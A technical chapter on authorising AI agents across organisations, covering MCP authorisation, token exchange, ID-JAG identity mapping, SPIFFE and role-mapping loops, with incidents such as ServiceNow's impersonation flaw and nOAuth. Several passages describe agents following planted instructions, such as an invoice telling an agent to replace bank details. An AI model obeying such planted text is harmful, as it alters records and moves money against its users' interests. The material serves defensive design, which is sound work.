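Step 4 guards against an attacker who runs one authorisation server and tries to collect credentials issued by another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the July revision made this comparison compulsory whenever the reply names an issuer. The revision also emphasises that a client's credentials belong to the server that issued them. Earlier versions already included the main OAuth mechanisms.

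The client must fill in the `resource` field even if the authorisation server does not support it. A correct request therefore doesn't guarantee a token with the correct audience, so Birch's server has to check the audience itself.

The ban on passing tokens along follows from the same reasoning. Suppose Alder's ledger has an MCP server that fetches delivery records from an older warehouse database. If the server forwarded the agent's token, the database would have to accept tokens addressed to the ledger. A thief with one of those tokens could then query the database directly, bypassing the ledger's checks. The database would also attribute the request to the agent, even though the ledger's server sent it.

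Token exchange can supply the separate token that the Model Context Protocol requires for such a call. In one example from the IETF's standard, a service exchanges the token it received for one that works only at a named backend and expires after a minute. If the ledger's server included an actor token in its request, the new token could also show that the server is now acting for Maya.

A token's scope can grow during a job. If Birch's server answers a call with error 403 because the token permits too little, a client acting for a user should request a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with the ones it now needs. The user keeps the earlier permissions, but the agent's authority increases with each request. The authorisation server should therefore apply the intersection rule to each request, so that the combined scope never exceeds what Maya and her agent's grant both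 allow.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where a developer adopts them. The chapter covers only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment, such as a setting on the user's computer.

### Servers that confuse one caller with another

Even a well-chosen token doesn't help if the server doesn't track which user it belongs to. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* and call it *caller identity confusion*. An MCP server often holds its own credentials for the system behind it. If it obtains permission during one user's session and stores the result without tying it to that user, the next caller can use that permission too.

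At Alder, Maya might sign in to a shared ledger server in the morning. In the afternoon, an agent working for a warehouse trainee asks the same server for suppliers' bank details. The server still holds Maya's authorisation, so it returns them. The trainee's agent has not stolen anything, and the ledger behind the server has no sign that the caller has changed.

Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program traced the code from each incoming tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a permission check along the way. When the code was inconclusive, the program ran the server and tried the call. It classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure.

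| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the stored result reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks during operation that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

These counts, added up from the paper's breakdown by category, total more than 2,846, so some servers evidently have more than one fault. The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the original 6,137 labeled neither secure nor insecure. About 53% of the labeled servers are insecure.

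Among servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of developer interest, only 23 (about 35%) counted as secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 stars or fewer.

In a check on 100 projects, the program found 92.3% of the authorisation logic in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates below 5%. The number of faults an attacker could use is less certain, because the attack requires a server that is already authorised and that the attacker's agent can reach. Huang and colleagues used a proxy to send calls to servers that normally run as local processes, many of which outsiders may be unable to reach. The total also includes servers with no check at all, which is a simpler fault than mixing up two callers.

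In a separate review of 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. They also describe servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud that sign in once at start-up with powerful credentials, then use those credentials for every caller.

Huang and colleagues blame the developers' implementations rather than the MCP specification, which leaves open how a server should store an authorisation. The July rules would prevent the mix-up at Alder if the ledger server followed them, because it would have to validate the trainee's token on the afternoon call and use that token's subject when it contacted the ledger. A server that validates each token but queries the ledger through one shared connection, opened with Maya's credentials, would still return the bank details.

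## Matching a person or agent to an account in another organisation

Before Birch can issue a token for its invoice tool, it has to decide which Birch account the token is for. Alder's sign-in service can confirm Maya's identity, but Birch assigns permissions to its own accounts. *Identity mapping* means finding the local account that corresponds to a principal from another trust domain. A wrong match undermines every later check. Even with a narrow, short-lived token that has the correct audience, the agent would still read another customer's invoices.

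### What makes a match safe

Suppose Birch runs a customer portal, where Maya's account has the number C-3318. Birch's mapping is a partial function:

```
map : (issuer, tenant, subject) ⇀ Birch account

map(Alder's sign-in service, Alder, u-48213) = C-3318
```

The issuer and subject come from the signed token. The *tenant* is the customer organisation Maya belongs to, which matters when one issuer serves several organisations. The mapping is a partial function, so each input leads to either one account or none. An *unmappable identity* is a principal for whom the receiving domain finds no single, trustworthy local account.

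Two inputs may lead to the same account. This is harmless if both belong to Maya, who might have an old and a new identifier because Alder replaced its sign-in service. If one belongs to Maya and the other to a colleague, Birch can't tell which of them did what.

The input, or *key*, must meet three conditions. It must be unique, so a name won't do, because Alder might employ two people called Maya Lind. It must never be reassigned. If Maya leaves and Alder gives her email address to a new trainee, a mapping based on that address will give the trainee Maya's account at Birch. Finally, it must come from an issuer that Birch trusts for exactly that set of identifiers. Birch can accept claims about Alder's staff from Alder's sign-in service, but it should ignore any claims from that service about the staff of Rowan, another Birch customer.

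A lookup that respects these conditions takes four steps:

1. Birch verifies the signature and finds the issuer on its own list of trusted issuers.
2. It confirms that it trusts this issuer for this tenant.
3. It searches for active accounts linked to the issuer, tenant and subject together.
4. It accepts the result only if there is exactly one account.

Code that takes the first row a database returns skips step 4 and may pick an account arbitrarily. Creating the link needs as much care as searching for it, because one wrong link affects every later call.

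### Cross App Access, step by step

An *identity provider* is a service that signs people in and confirms their identity to other applications. If Birch's portal accepts Alder's sign-in service as an identity provider, Maya can open the portal with her Alder account. With this arrangement, called *single sign-on*, Birch already has a link from her Alder identifier to C-3318.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define a way to reuse that link when one application calls another. The pattern's informal name is Cross App Access. The signed statement at its centre is the ID-JAG, short for the draft's title. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

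Both companies have to prepare. Alder registers the agent with its own sign-in service and with Birch's authorisation server. Birch lists Alder's service as a trusted issuer, and Alder's administrators decide which Birch scopes the agent may request for its users. A call then proceeds as follows:

1. Maya signs in through Alder's service. The agent receives an *identity assertion*, a signed statement about her with the agent as its audience.
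2. The agent asks Alder's service to exchange the assertion for an ID-JAG. The request names Birch's authorisation server as the audience and can also specify the invoice tool and the scope.
3. Alder's service checks that the assertion was meant for this agent and consults the administrators' rules. It may refuse, or grant less than the agent requested.
4. The agent authenticates to Birch's authorisation server with its own credentials and presents the ID-JAG.
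5. Birch's server validates the ID-JAG, looks up Maya's Birch account and decides what access to give.
6. The server issues its own access token, which the agent sends with its calls to the invoice tool.

Maya never sees an approval page from Birch, because Alder's administrators have approved the connection for her. Decoded, the ID-JAG might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
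  "sub": "u-48213",
  "tenant": "alder",
  "aud": "https://auth.birch.example",
  "aud_tenant": "customer-042",
  "aud_sub": "C-3318",
  "client_id": "alder-accounts-agent",
  "resource": "https://invoices.birch.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "email": "maya@alder.example",
  "jti": "5d1c7e90",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

| Claim | What it identifies | Required? |
|---|---|---|
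| `iss` | The identity provider that signed the ID-JAG | Yes |
| `sub` | Maya, by the provider's identifier | Yes |
| `aud` | The one authorisation server that may accept the ID-JAG | Yes |
| `client_id` | The agent's software, as registered at Birch | Yes |
| `tenant` | Maya's organisation, at a provider that serves several | In some shared services |
| `aud_tenant` | Maya's organisation, by Birch's identifier | No |
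| `aud_sub` | Maya, by Birch's identifier | No, but the draft recommends this, `email` or both |
| `email` | Maya's email address | No, but the draft recommends this, `aud_sub` or both |

Birch must reject the ID-JAG if `client_id` differs from the client that authenticated in step 4, so a thief who copies the ID-JAG also needs the agent's credentials to use it. For the same reason, the draft recommends the scheme only for programs that can keep a credential secret. Maya's agent qualifies because it runs on Alder's servers. An application on her laptop might not, and should send her to Birch's approval page instead.

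### Which identifiers Birch may rely on

Some identity providers give each application a different identifier for the same person, so that the applications cannot combine their records about that person. For example, Alder's ledger might receive "maya" and Birch might receive "u-48213". The ID-JAG has to contain the identifier that Birch would receive at sign-on. If Alder's service used "maya" instead, Birch would find no matching account.

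An identifier may also be unique only within one tenant. Suppose Alder and Rowan both rent their sign-in service from a provider that uses one issuer address for all its customers. Each company might have a user "u-48213", so the issuer and subject would not distinguish Maya from somebody at Rowan. In this case, Parecki and colleagues require the combination of issuer, tenant and subject to be unique. The agent's `client_id` can have the same problem if Birch assigns client names separately for each customer.

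Alder's service uses `aud_sub` to name the Birch account directly. Birch doesn't have to search for it, but depends on Alder's records. Birch should confirm that the account belongs to Alder before using it, because a mistyped number could identify one of Rowan's accounts instead.

Email is the weakest of the permitted identifiers. The draft allows Birch to use it to find a user who has never signed in to the portal, or to create an account automatically, and leaves Birch to choose the safeguards. A cautious design would accept an email address only from the issuer responsible for its domain. It would use the address once, to propose a link, then store the issuer, tenant and subject and use those to identify the user afterwards.

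Birch may know its users by an identifier from SAML, an older standard for single sign-on. Version 04 of the draft added an optional field, `sub_id`, that can carry this identifier and the name of the SAML issuer. Birch must first validate the ID-JAG's own issuer and signature, and must not treat the SAML issuer's name as evidence of who sent the ID-JAG. It may use the SAML identifier only if its own configuration or trusted federation records link the two issuers. Without this rule, Rowan's identity provider could claim to act for Maya by signing an ID-JAG in its own name and entering Alder's SAML issuer in `sub_id`.

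Stytch's *Cross App Access (XAA) Flow* describes a matching procedure close to the safe lookup. Stytch, which sells sign-in software, first looks for a user who has signed in through the same connection with the same subject. If there is none, it compares the subject with an "external ID" stored for users in that organisation. Neither method uses email, but the second is reliable only if the external IDs were filled in correctly.

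### What Birch still decides for itself

Birch's server can refuse a valid ID-JAG, or it can apply the intersection rule and leave out any scope that C-3318 lacks.

The draft advises Birch against issuing a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Without one, the agent has to present an ID-JAG again when its access token expires, and has to return to Alder if the ID-JAG has expired too. Alder can then stop the access of someone who has left. How long this takes depends on the access token lifetime Birch chooses, which is 24 hours in the draft's examples.

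Birch learns less about the agent than about Maya, because agents that share one registration also share a `client_id`. The ID-JAG can carry an `act` field, but the draft does not define when to include it or how an identity provider should check an actor's token. The draft warns that a client could combine a valid token for Maya with an unrelated actor's token and so overstate that actor's authority. Until a further standard covers this, Birch needs a separate registration for each agent it wants to treat differently.

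Alder's service also has to know the agent's `client_id` at Birch, which may differ from its name at Alder. Administrators can maintain a list that matches each agent's name to its `client_id`. Alternatively, the agent can use the same web address as its identifier everywhere, and that address hosts a description of the software.

An ID-JAG covers only one crossing of a trust boundary. If Birch's agent needed delivery records from an independent haulage company, it could not forward the ID-JAG Maya's agent presented. The haulage company would need a new one from an identity provider it trusts, or some other form of authorisation.

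As of 22 October 2026, the latest version of the draft by Parecki and colleagues was 04, dated 21 May 2026 and due to expire on 22 November. The IETF's OAuth working group had not yet submitted the draft for approval. Companies can keep using a draft after it expires, but the details of this one are likely to change.

### Identity chaining without a common provider

Birch may have no single sign-on arrangement with Alder. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two exchanges without requiring a shared identity provider. The agent obtains a signed grant from Alder's authorisation server and presents it to Birch's authorisation server, which issues an access token. By August 2026 the draft was in the queue for publication as an IETF standard.

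The two authorisation servers still have to trust each other. Usually Birch records Alder's public keys and notes that Alder may issue grants. The draft does not specify why Birch should trust Alder, or what kind of token the agent must start with. In a mailing-list discussion with Nanduri (2026), Parecki called ID-JAG a special case of identity chaining, optimised for when both sides already use the same provider.

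Nanduri wanted to use ID-JAG between two applications inside one company. The ID-JAG draft prohibits an identity provider from accepting its own ID-JAG within the same trust domain, because that could widen access unintentionally. Nanduri argued that audience checks, short lifetimes and an intersection of scopes would make this safe. Version 04 keeps the prohibition but clarifies that one piece of software may both issue and accept an ID-JAG if the ID-JAG crosses a boundary between tenants or customers. Alder can use ordinary token exchange for calls between its own agents and ledger.

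Without single sign-on, Birch has no ready-made link to Maya's account, so one of the two servers has to translate her identifier. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a user who is "johndoe@a.example" in one domain and "doe.john@b.example" in the other. The first server may translate the identifier when it writes the grant, or the second may do so when it issues the access token.

Birch has good reason to do the translation itself, because it knows when an account closes or changes owner and can limit each issuer to that customer's accounts. If Alder translated, Birch would have to accept Alder's choice of account or repeat the lookup to check it. Whichever organisation translates, Birch's server must deny the request if it cannot identify the subject.

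The grant is a *bearer token*, so whoever holds it can try to use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, single use and client authentication to limit the damage from theft. They recommend naming only one authorisation server as the audience, so that Birch cannot present Alder's grant to a third company. ID-JAG requires a single audience. The drawback of single use is that an agent whose access token expires needs a new grant from Alder even if the old one has not expired.

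### Programs that act for no one in particular

Alder's nightly stock count has no user to map, so Birch has to recognise the program itself, which engineers call a *workload*. Schwenkschuster and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a system that builds and tests software needs to upload the result to another company's service.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads. Alder's stock agent might have the identifier `spiffe://alder.example/agents/stock-count`, where `alder.example` is the trust domain and the rest names the program. Alder's SPIFFE system gives the running program a short-lived signed document that proves its right to the name, so nobody has to store a password in the program's configuration.

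*Federation* lets Birch verify such a document. Alder publishes its public keys in a file called a trust bundle. Birch configures the name of Alder's trust domain, the address of the bundle and a way to authenticate that address, then fetches the bundle regularly because the keys change. When the stock agent calls, Birch reads the trust domain in the agent's identifier and checks the signature against that domain's bundle alone. A document signed with Rowan's keys therefore fails the check if its identifier begins with `spiffe://alder.example`. This satisfies the condition that an issuer's signature be accepted only for its own identifiers.

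Birch still has to map the name to a local service account or write a rule for it, because SPIFFE authenticates a program but doesn't authorise it to do anything. Many copies of an agent can share one name, and Alder could later give that name to a different program. The name also doesn't identify Maya, so a call that needs both identities could use SPIFFE to authenticate the agent's software and an ID-JAG to identify her.

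### Enterprise-Managed Authorization in MCP

Under MCP's standard procedure, Maya approves a connection in her browser for each server her agent uses. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (2026) describes three problems this causes in a large company: administrators lose track of which agents can reach which systems, users connect unvetted tools, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

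Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, uses ID-JAG to move the approval to the company's identity provider. Maya signs in once. Her agent's MCP client obtains an ID-JAG for Birch and exchanges it at the authorisation server that protects Birch's MCP server. Alder's administrators decide which servers and scopes to allow, and can see and withdraw the connections in one place. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity system, is one product that can take part in this exchange.

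The extension removes approval requests, which are inconvenient but provide a weak safeguard, because a user asked to approve an unexpected connection might notice that something is wrong. With central approval, an agent that follows a planted instruction can connect to any server on the approved list without Maya seeing a request. Alder should therefore approve servers separately for each group of users and agents, with the smallest useful scope. The extension also does not work with a supplier whose authorisation server does not trust Alder's identity provider.

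### ServiceNow: an email address without proof

A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests, shows what happens when a system accepts an identifier from someone with no authority to vouch for it. ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack pass a user's messages to its chatbot, so the chatbot has to establish which program is calling and for which user.

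AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, traced it to two design decisions in connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Every customer's system used the same secret to authenticate the calling program, and the system then matched the caller to a user account by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret could therefore act as any user whose email address they knew, at any customer where the connections were active, without a password or a second authentication factor.

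AppOmni considered the direct risk from these two faults fairly small, because an attacker could send messages but not receive the replies. AI agents made the risk much larger, because ServiceNow supplied customers with an agent that could create records in any table. In a demonstration, AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello used this agent to create a new administrator account. The agent followed his instruction because the system had matched the request to an existing administrator.

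AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems on 30 October and supplied patches for the rest, according to CyberScoop, which gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), was published on 12 January 2026.

A separate secret for each customer would have limited the damage from a stolen secret to one customer, but the thief could still have impersonated every user there. AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication before linking an account. Birch could get similar protection by making Maya sign in through Alder before it creates the link. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs did not show whether someone had impersonated the user, which makes impersonation harder to investigate afterwards. A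 useful log would record the issuer, the key, the matching method and the chosen account.

### nOAuth: a genuine token with a changeable address

The security company Descope disclosed a different mapping flaw in June 2023 and named it nOAuth. It affected applications that accepted Microsoft work accounts from any organisation and recognised returning users by email address. An administrator of any organisation using Microsoft's identity service could enter an email address for an account without proving that the organisation owned the address. The applications could then mistake an outsider's account for that of the address's real owner.

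Microsoft had signed the token, and the organisation and account fields in it correctly identified the outsider. The applications ignored those fields and matched on one that the outsider's administrator controlled. Stronger sign-in rules at the victim's company would not have helped, because the outsider never signed in there.

Microsoft advised developers to stop using email to identify users, and began to leave unverified addresses out of tokens for newly registered applications. Two years later, in 2025, Semperis, another security company, tested 104 applications from Microsoft's gallery and found that nine (about 9%) were still vulnerable. A sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate.

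Birch would still make the same mistake after adopting ID-JAG if it matched users on the `email` field. To test for this, Birch can set up two trusted test issuers and have the second send a valid ID-JAG with the email address of a user who belongs to the first. The request must not reach that user's account. If the user's address changes at the first issuer, Birch should still find the same account.

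### Candidate keys and how they fail

The combination of issuer, tenant and subject is the best default for people, although even that breaks when a company replaces its identity provider.

| Key | How it fails | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Two people share it, or one person changes it | Showing a person's name on screen |
| Email address | The company reassigns it, or an issuer asserts an address it does not control | Proposing a first link, after checking the domain and the user's sign-in |
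| Employee number or other external ID | Another company uses the same number, or an administrator mistypes it | Matching within one tenant, if the company never reuses numbers |
| `sub` alone | Two issuers use the same value | None across trust domains |
| `iss` + `sub` | Two tenants of a shared issuer use the same value | An issuer that serves one organisation |
| `iss` + `tenant` + `sub` | The organisation changes provider, so existing links no longer match | Default key for people |
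| `aud_sub` | The sender's records are out of date or point to another customer's account | Direct lookup, limited to accounts of the sender's organisation |
| SAML name alone | The same name means different people under different issuers or applications | Only where local policy defines it as the full identifier |
| `client_id` | Many agents share one registration, and it identifies no user | Recognising the calling software |
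| SPIFFE ID | Many copies share it, or the organisation gives the name to another program | Recognising a workload, checked against its own domain's keys |

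## Translating roles and permissions between organisations

A correct match identifies C-3318 as Maya's account at Birch, but it does not settle what she or her agent may do there. Alder describes their permissions in its own terms, and the same words can have other meanings at Birch:

| Term | Meaning at Alder | Meaning at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| "Manager" | An employee who can change suppliers' bank details | A customer's representative who can place orders and dispute invoices |
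| "Read" | View a record on screen | View a record and download everything attached to it |
| `invoice:write` | Add a note to a supplier's invoice | Issue, change or cancel an invoice |

If Birch assumed that Alder's terms meant the same as its own, an agent that Alder trusts to add notes could cancel invoices, even though its token's signature was genuine and the account was correct.

Most companies group permissions into *roles*, each with the permissions a particular job requires. A senior role usually includes the permissions of the roles below it. *Role mapping* links a role in one organisation to a role in another, so that people who hold the first may also use the second. A single link can grant too many permissions, as in the table, and several links that each look reasonable alone can be harmful in combination.

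### What secure interoperation requires

*The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1993) sets two conditions for connecting systems that have separate rules. Anything a system allows internally must remain allowed after the connection (the *autonomy principle*), and anything it forbids internally must remain forbidden, including by an indirect route (the *security principle*).

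Their example is a company merger. At a research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he cannot read hers. A corporation buys the organisation. Its vice president, Charles, has a secretary, Diana, who can read his files. Charles then gets access to Alice's project papers, which seems natural. If Bob also gets access to Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles.

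Gong and Qian represent each system as a graph in which an arrow from u to v means that u can access v. Administrators propose a set of cross-links between the systems and may also list links that they forbid. The connected system is secure if it uses no forbidden link and meets this condition:

```
For every u and v in the same system:
u can reach v after the connection  ⇔  u could reach v before it
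```

The condition covers only pairs within one system. Gong and Qian permit any new access between systems unless someone has explicitly forbidden it, and their forbidden list covers only direct links. A company that adopts their definition unchanged could therefore pass the check while outsiders reach its records through a third company.

### How a clerk becomes a manager

Suppose Maya's role in Alder's ledger is clerk. A manager can do everything a clerk can and also change suppliers' bank details. Birch has a viewer role for reading invoices and a more senior editor role.

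Birch's administrators let Alder's clerks act as Birch viewers so that the clerks can look up invoices. Months later, Birch's accounts team, who are all viewers, need to keep Birch's bank details up to date in Alder's ledger. Manager is the only Alder role that can change bank details, so a different administrator lets Birch viewers act as Alder managers.

The graph now has four arrows. One runs from manager to clerk inside Alder, and another from editor to viewer inside Birch. The other two cross between the organisations, from Alder clerk to Birch viewer and from Birch viewer to Alder manager. The arrows therefore lead from clerk to viewer and then to manager.

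An agent could take this route without intending to cheat. Maya's agent, acting as a Birch viewer, hands its question to Birch's agent, which calls Alder's ledger in the same role. Alder's server translates "Birch viewer" into "manager". If the invoice contained a planted instruction to replace Birch's bank details, the ledger would accept the change, even though Maya could not make it herself. The intersection rule would block the change if Alder's server still had Maya's permissions to compare, but the translation into a Birch role dropped them.

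A reachability check finds the fault in three steps:

1. For each role, follow the arrows inside its own organisation and list every role they lead to.
2. Repeat this with the cross-links included, but list only roles in the starting organisation.
3. Compare the lists. Any addition is a violation, and the path to it contains the links that caused it.

| Starting role | Roles in its own organisation, without cross-links | With cross-links |
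|---|---|---|
| Alder clerk | Clerk | Clerk, **manager** |
| Alder manager | Manager, clerk | Manager, clerk |
| Birch viewer | Viewer | Viewer |
| Birch editor | Editor, viewer | Editor, viewer |

Removing either cross-link would break the path, but it would not affect both companies equally. *SERAT* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2005) discusses a nearly identical loop between two organisations and objects that cutting one link shuts out one side's users while the other side keeps its access. In this case Alder should remove the link from viewer to manager, because it gives Birch's staff far more access than they need, while the link from clerk to viewer grants only what Maya's job requires.

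Birch's staff still need a way to update the bank details. Alder might create a "supplier contact" role that can change only Birch's own entry, and link Birch's viewer role to it. The damage would be smaller, but the check would fail again, because an Alder clerk could reach the supplier contact role through Birch's viewer role. Birch has to split its viewer role in two. Alder's clerks would get a "customer viewer" role, and the link to Alder would start from a "billing contact" role that only Birch's employees hold, so no path would lead from clerk to supplier contact.

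### The cost of checking and repairing

A computer can easily check a set of links, but choosing the best repair can be very hard. Gong and Qian show that several problems are *NP-complete*, so nobody knows a method that solves every case of them in *polynomial time*, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Is a given set of links secure? | Polynomial time, with work bounded by the cube of the number of entities |
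| Is there a secure set that keeps at least K of the proposed links? | NP-complete |
| Is there a secure arrangement that allows at least K accesses, direct and indirect? | NP-complete |
| Find a secure set to which no other proposed link can be added | Polynomial time |
| Can K or fewer of the proposed links provide the same access as all of them? | NP-complete |

The second result holds even when each system contains only two entities and one permitted access. Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of links of the best one. Gong and Qian add in *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996) that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no algorithm can solve every case.

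These limits matter less to two companies with a small number of links, because even twenty proposed links have only about a million combinations, and a computer can test them all. For larger sets, administrators can use the method in the table's fourth row, which starts with no cross-links, adds the proposed ones one at a time, and skips any that would cause a violation. They should begin with the links they need most, because a link accepted early may exclude two that are more useful.

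The layout of the connections also affects how much checking is needed. Gong and Qian prove that if several systems each connect only to one central system, the whole is secure exactly when each connected pair is secure. The same holds for any tree, which is a layout with no loops. If Alder's suppliers have links only with Alder, Alder can check each link separately.

Checking role mappings one pair of organisations at a time can miss privilege escalation through a ring of mappings. Suppose Alder clerks may act as Birch viewers, Birch viewers as dispatchers at a haulage company, and those dispatchers as Alder managers. Each pair of companies has only one mapping between them and passes its own check, but an Alder clerk can follow all three mappings to gain an Alder manager's permissions.

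### Translating roles as requests arrive

*IRBAC 2000* (Kapadia, Al-Muhtadi and colleagues, 2000) uses dynamic role translation. *TCloud* (Ullah, Zheng and Zhou, 2013) describes the scheme as a set of associations from roles in a foreign hierarchy to roles in the local one. With these associations, Birch does not have to assign a role to each visitor separately, but they can form the same loops as any other cross-links.

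A reachability check also misses some conflicts between roles. *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies*, by Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, gives an example in which a county treasurer's office is linked to a county clerk's office. The treasurer's tax collection manager may take on the role of assessment clerk or billing clerk, but nobody may use both at once. The links let the manager act as a billing clerk while receiving an assessment clerk's permissions through the other office. Because the manager was already allowed to take on either role, only a rule about the combination can detect the fault. Alder forbids anyone to both correct deliveries and approve payments, so it should test for that pair of permissions separately.

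Shafiq and colleagues use integer programming, a method of finding the best set of yes-or-no choices within fixed limits, to choose which links to remove. They maximise access between the organisations without breaking any organisation's security rules. An organisation can also agree to give up some autonomy, within a limit, in return for more sharing.

Removing links in advance requires someone who can see every organisation's roles and who repeats the calculation whenever an organisation changes its policy. *Secure Collaboration in Mediator-Free Environments* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2005) proposes keeping all the links and checking the route of each request instead. Every request carries a signed list of the roles used so far. An organisation that finds one of its own roles on the list refuses to grant a role higher than that one. Alder would refuse the route "clerk, viewer, manager"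 but accept "viewer, manager" from someone who had started at Birch.

In *SERAT*, Shehab and colleagues add a stricter option, under which an indirect route may never give more access than a direct link between the first and last organisations. This prevents the new access between organisations that Gong and Qian's definition allows. An organisation can also limit how many others a request may pass through.

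Alder could not get this protection from today's OAuth tokens alone, because the nested `act` entries record the actors but not the roles they used. The scheme also relies on honest administrators in each organisation. It would stop Maya's agent from becoming a manager but would leave Birch's viewers with too much access to Alder's ledger, so Alder would still need the narrower role.

### Where current agent systems lose meaning

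Agent protocols mostly pass scopes, not roles, between organisations. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP and A2A as coarse-grained, and Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth has no mapping between scopes and an agent's capabilities. For example, a Birch token might permit `invoice:write` while Birch's agent offers to correct quantities and issue credit notes. OAuth does not define whether the scope covers either task, so Birch has to decide and tell Alder.

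Ibrahim and Li point out that a scope limits what an application may do for a user but doesn't define what the user may do. They instead use relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from facts such as who owns a document. They add delegation rules to an organisation's existing permissions, which stay unchanged.

Birch could avoid some translation by checking relationships instead of roles. Its records show that account C-3318 belongs to the customer Alder and that invoice B-2087 is addressed to Alder, so Birch can let the account read the invoice whatever Alder calls Maya's job. Loops are still a danger, however. The systems Ibrahim and Li build on require a graph without loops, but Alder and Birch keep separate graphs, and the path from clerk to manager appears only when someone joins them.

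A restriction can also be lost between a policy and a tool. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the recipient and the content correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. Although every component follows its own rules, the mail service validates the credential and would deliver any message to anyone.

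Maya's agent could run into the same fault. Suppose Alder's policy lets it read only invoice B-2087, but the token for Birch carries the scope `invoices.read`. Birch would correctly return any invoice addressed to Alder. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a formula:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. In Maya's case the left side includes reading B-1950, an older invoice, and the right side does not, so the condition fails. It would hold if Birch enforced an invoice number in the token, or if Alder's gateway blocked requests for any other invoice.

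Under this condition, controls may block some actions the policy allows, which prevents some useful work, but they must not allow any action the policy does not. A computer can check the condition if the policy and the tool's effects are both written in a suitably simple formal language, α includes every resource a call might touch, and the agent has no way around the checks.

Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which list the data a tool can read or send, who receives it, and what the tool can change. A contract for Birch's invoice tool would show Alder that "read" includes attachments. But if Birch leaves out an effect, Alder's check will miss it, and if Birch lists effects the tool cannot have, Alder may block legitimate calls.

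### Setting up and maintaining a mapping

Birch should choose the narrowest local role that covers the operations Maya's agent needs, such as viewing one customer's invoices. If the closest role also permits cancelling invoices, Birch should create a narrower one. *Inter-domain role mapping and least privilege* (Chen and Crampton, 2007) connects role mapping with sessions, in which a user activates only some of the available roles. When the agent calls, Birch can activate the customer viewer role alone, even if C-3318 can also place orders.

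Onward mapping should be off by default. A role that Birch gives to visitors should not lead to a role at Alder or anywhere else until someone has run the reachability check on the whole path. For a check between the two companies, Alder needs to know only which links back to Alder someone can reach by starting from each Birch role open to Alder's users, so Birch need not disclose its full list of roles. If a third company has links with both, the check must include its links too.

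Both companies should repeat the check whenever either one changes a role, even if the cross-links stay the same. Suppose Birch decides to give customer viewers the permissions of billing contacts so that customers can update their own payment details. This change within Birch would reopen a path from Alder's clerks to the supplier contact role. Birch should run the check before the change takes effect, and Alder can test the result by signing in as a clerk, entering Birch as a customer viewer and trying to change the bank details in Alder's ledger.

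## When no local identity matches

Birch can give Maya the customer viewer role only after it finds her account. If the lookup finds no single, trustworthy account, her identity is unmappable, but Birch still has to answer her agent's call. A refusal protects Birch's data, though it may also stop useful work because of one missing database entry. To choose a better answer, Birch needs to know why the lookup failed.

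### Six reasons for a failed match

**Unknown issuer.** If Birch does not list Alder's sign-in service as trusted, it has no reason to believe anything in the token, including Maya's name. The signature proves only that the token came from someone who holds a certain key. For ID-JAG, the signed grant that carries Maya's identity from Alder to Birch, Parecki and colleagues require Birch to list the issuer and also to configure how that issuer's users correspond to local accounts and which client software each grant belongs to.

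Birch trusts Alder's service and has good evidence of who Maya is, but it has no local account linked to her identity. She may never have used the portal, or she may have opened an account with a password before the companies set up single sign-on.

**An identifier may match several accounts.** Suppose Birch takes over a competitor that also supplied Alder and merges the two customer lists. Maya's identifier now matches both C-3318 and C-7702. If one of them belongs to a colleague, choosing the wrong account would give Maya's agent the colleague's permissions and put the colleague's name in the log.

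A deleted account can look just like one that never existed, but creating a new account for Maya would restore access that someone decided to end. Birch needs to keep a record of deleted accounts and the identifiers linked to them. Reassigning an account is more dangerous because the lookup succeeds. If Birch gave C-3318 to Maya's successor and left the old link in place, Maya's token would open the successor's account. Birch can catch this by giving each new holder a new internal number and storing that number in the link.

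Alder's nightly stock-count agent doesn't act for a particular user, so there is nobody to look up. ID-JAG cannot cover this case because the exchange starts from a signed statement about a person.

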